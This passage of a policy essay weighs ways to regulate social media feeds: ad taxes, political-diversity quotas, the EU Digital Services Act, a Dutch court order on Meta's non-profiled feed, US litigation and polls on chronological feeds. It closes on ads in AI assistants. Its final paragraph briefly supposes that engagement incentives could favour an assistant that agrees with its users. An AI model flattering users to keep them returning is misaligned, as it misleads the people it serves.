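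If a company does switch to subscriptions, users who can't or won't pay bear some of the harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's simulations suggest this group would be large. They also put profits from subscriptions and ads so close together that even a low tax rate might make a company switch. Yet Meta still gets nearly all its revenue from ads, which suggests either that the real gap is wider or that managers don't want to risk the company on the basis of a simulation.

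The taxes that governments have passed so far are too low to show whether a tax would change platforms' business model. Stern Strategy Group, which represents Romer as a speaker, compares a law Maryland passed in February 2021 to his plan, but the law's rates are only 2.5 to 10 percent. Austria has taxed online advertising at 5 percent since 2020. Google responded by adding a 5 percent fee for ads shown there, so advertisers paid the tax and Google's business model stayed the same.

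These arguments also have little to do with political balance. The harm in the 2025 model comes from people buying the wrong products, and the model takes the platform's content as given, as the Facebook simulations do. Acemoglu and Johnson do blame advertising for hate speech and extremism, but they support this mainly with examples, such as Facebook's role in Myanmar. A platform funded by subscriptions would owe none of the tax even if its posts were polite but politically one-sided.

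### Requiring feeds to include the other side

Acemoglu has also argued for regulation on political grounds. "Information relevant for politics in some level is a public good," he said in an interview that PPC Land reported. He gave the example of a mayor who measurably improves public services but whose record appears on social media as a complete failure. Voters then struggle to hold anyone to account, and no single user or platform suffers all of the resulting harm.

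A diversity standard, which would require a platform to show each user some content from the other political side, would address this more directly than a tax. In the filter-bubble model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the platform separates the two sides only for unreliable articles. A law that forced it to mix the sides would expose those articles to criticism, so people would share them less. Voters, and then the parties, would move closer together.

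But a standard that looks only at the overall mix may not change anything. Suppose a user sees 100 articles. Seventy are reliable and come equally from both sides, and the other 30 are unreliable and all come from her own side. The opposing side supplies 35 percent of her feed, so a rule requiring 30 percent would already be satisfied, even if no one on the opposing side saw the unreliable articles. To have the effect the model predicts, the rule would have to cover unreliable articles separately, so someone would need to judge articles' reliability as well as their politics.

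The platform would also choose how to comply. It could pick the other side's silliest or angriest posts, which would count towards the quota and might get more comments than a reasonable argument. Or it could put the required posts where few people scroll.

The Facebook experiment with like-minded sources suggests that platforms might be able to meet a modest standard without losing much revenue, since people's time on the site barely changed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is less encouraging, because people reported worse experiences when it added content from both sides.

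As with bridging, someone would also have to decide what counts as the other side. A regulator could publish an official list, but it would be telling citizens which opinions oppose theirs, and a government could use the list to promote its allies. A platform could avoid labels by using a bridging rule like the one behind Community Notes, but a user could agree with every post in such a feed and never see a serious argument against her views.

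In the US, courts would probably strike down a law requiring platforms to show politically diverse posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance", which is close to what a diversity requirement would do.

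### Laws that let users switch the ranking off

Legislators have mostly given users more control rather than defining balance. The most important example is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main factors that determine what users see. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

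A feed without profiling can still rank posts by engagement rather than by date. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, so it uses everyone's engagement instead of the user's own. This may weaken filter bubbles, but it doesn't remove the advantage of provocative posts.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Act go further. They require the largest platforms to assess whether their systems, including their rankings, harm civic debate or elections, and to take reasonable steps to reduce serious risks. This could in principle cover a ranking that places fair reporting far down the feed. But the Act doesn't define a balanced feed or set a quota for opposing views, so a company has a lot of freedom to decide what the risk is and how to respond to it.

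A Dutch case showed how much small design details matter. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users had to look for it, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after a while. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued. In October 2025, a few weeks before a Dutch general election, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

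Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that the Australian government was moving ahead in September 2026 with a plan to make algorithms opt-in, so that users would get a ranked feed only if they asked for one. This could matter far more than the right to opt out, since Stray estimated that only 1 or 2 percent of users touch most of the controls they already have. Users who now stay with ranked feeds out of inertia would stay with chronological ones for the same reason.

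Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly responded to such plans by saying that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. He suggests that less scrolling might be good for society even though it is bad for the companies. That may be true, but spending less time on a feed doesn't necessarily give users a more balanced mix of political content. A chronological feed doesn't broaden the mix for someone who follows accounts from only one side, and on Facebook in 2020 it contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed did.

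American states have concentrated on children. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that require a parent's consent before platforms can show minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds that select posts using data about the user. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the restrictions on feeds but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes.

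The reasoning matters for adults too. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court protected feeds that reflect a company's own standards about what to publish, but it left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. Ranking purely by predicted engagement comes closer to the second kind. A company that wants constitutional protection therefore has some reason to stress its editorial judgement, although such companies have told politicians for years that their software merely gives people what they want. Courts may also more readily accept a law that restricts the use of personal data than one that requires a feed to contain particular opinions.

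### Which feed people say they want

The companies are at least right that people say they prefer chronological feeds. In a 2026 survey of Americans, 46 percent chose a chronological feed and 26 percent an algorithmic one, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But the heaviest social media users preferred the algorithmic feed, by 44 percent to 38 percent.

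Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets this as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. But it could easily be that people who enjoy ranked feeds use them more. Age could also explain part of the gap. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 percent to 30, and that group's support for them had risen from 38 percent in March 2023. Older adults preferred chronological feeds by 57 percent to 16.

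A referendum on feeds would therefore give a different result from a count of the minutes people spend on them. Each person has one vote, but someone who scrolls for three hours sees many more ads than someone who checks in for five minutes. If the heaviest users prefer ranking, a company that switched everyone to a chronological feed would please most of its users and annoy the ones who bring in the most money. The poll didn't ask about political balance, and a preference for newest-first posts may only mean that people want to see what their friends post.

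### Ads in AI assistants

Acemoglu and Johnson expected generative AI to make individually targeted ads more profitable. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on the free version and the cheapest paid one. It promised that ads wouldn't influence the answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as politics, and that it wouldn't optimise for time spent in the app. The following month Anthropic said that its rival assistant, Claude, would carry no ads, partly because they would create an incentive to increase engagement.

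The maker of an AI assistant faces a choice similar to a social media company's, with some differences. Users supply a feed's posts for free, whereas the assistant's maker has to pay for the computing power behind every answer, so a longer conversation isn't automatically more profitable. An assistant also writes its own answers, so it could produce a balanced one on request instead of having to find one. But its maker still wants people to return, whether it earns money from subscriptions or ads, and people may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Under OpenAI's rule, a conversation about abortion law earns nothing from ads, but a user who liked the answer may return the next day to ask about running shoes, and that conversation could carry ads.
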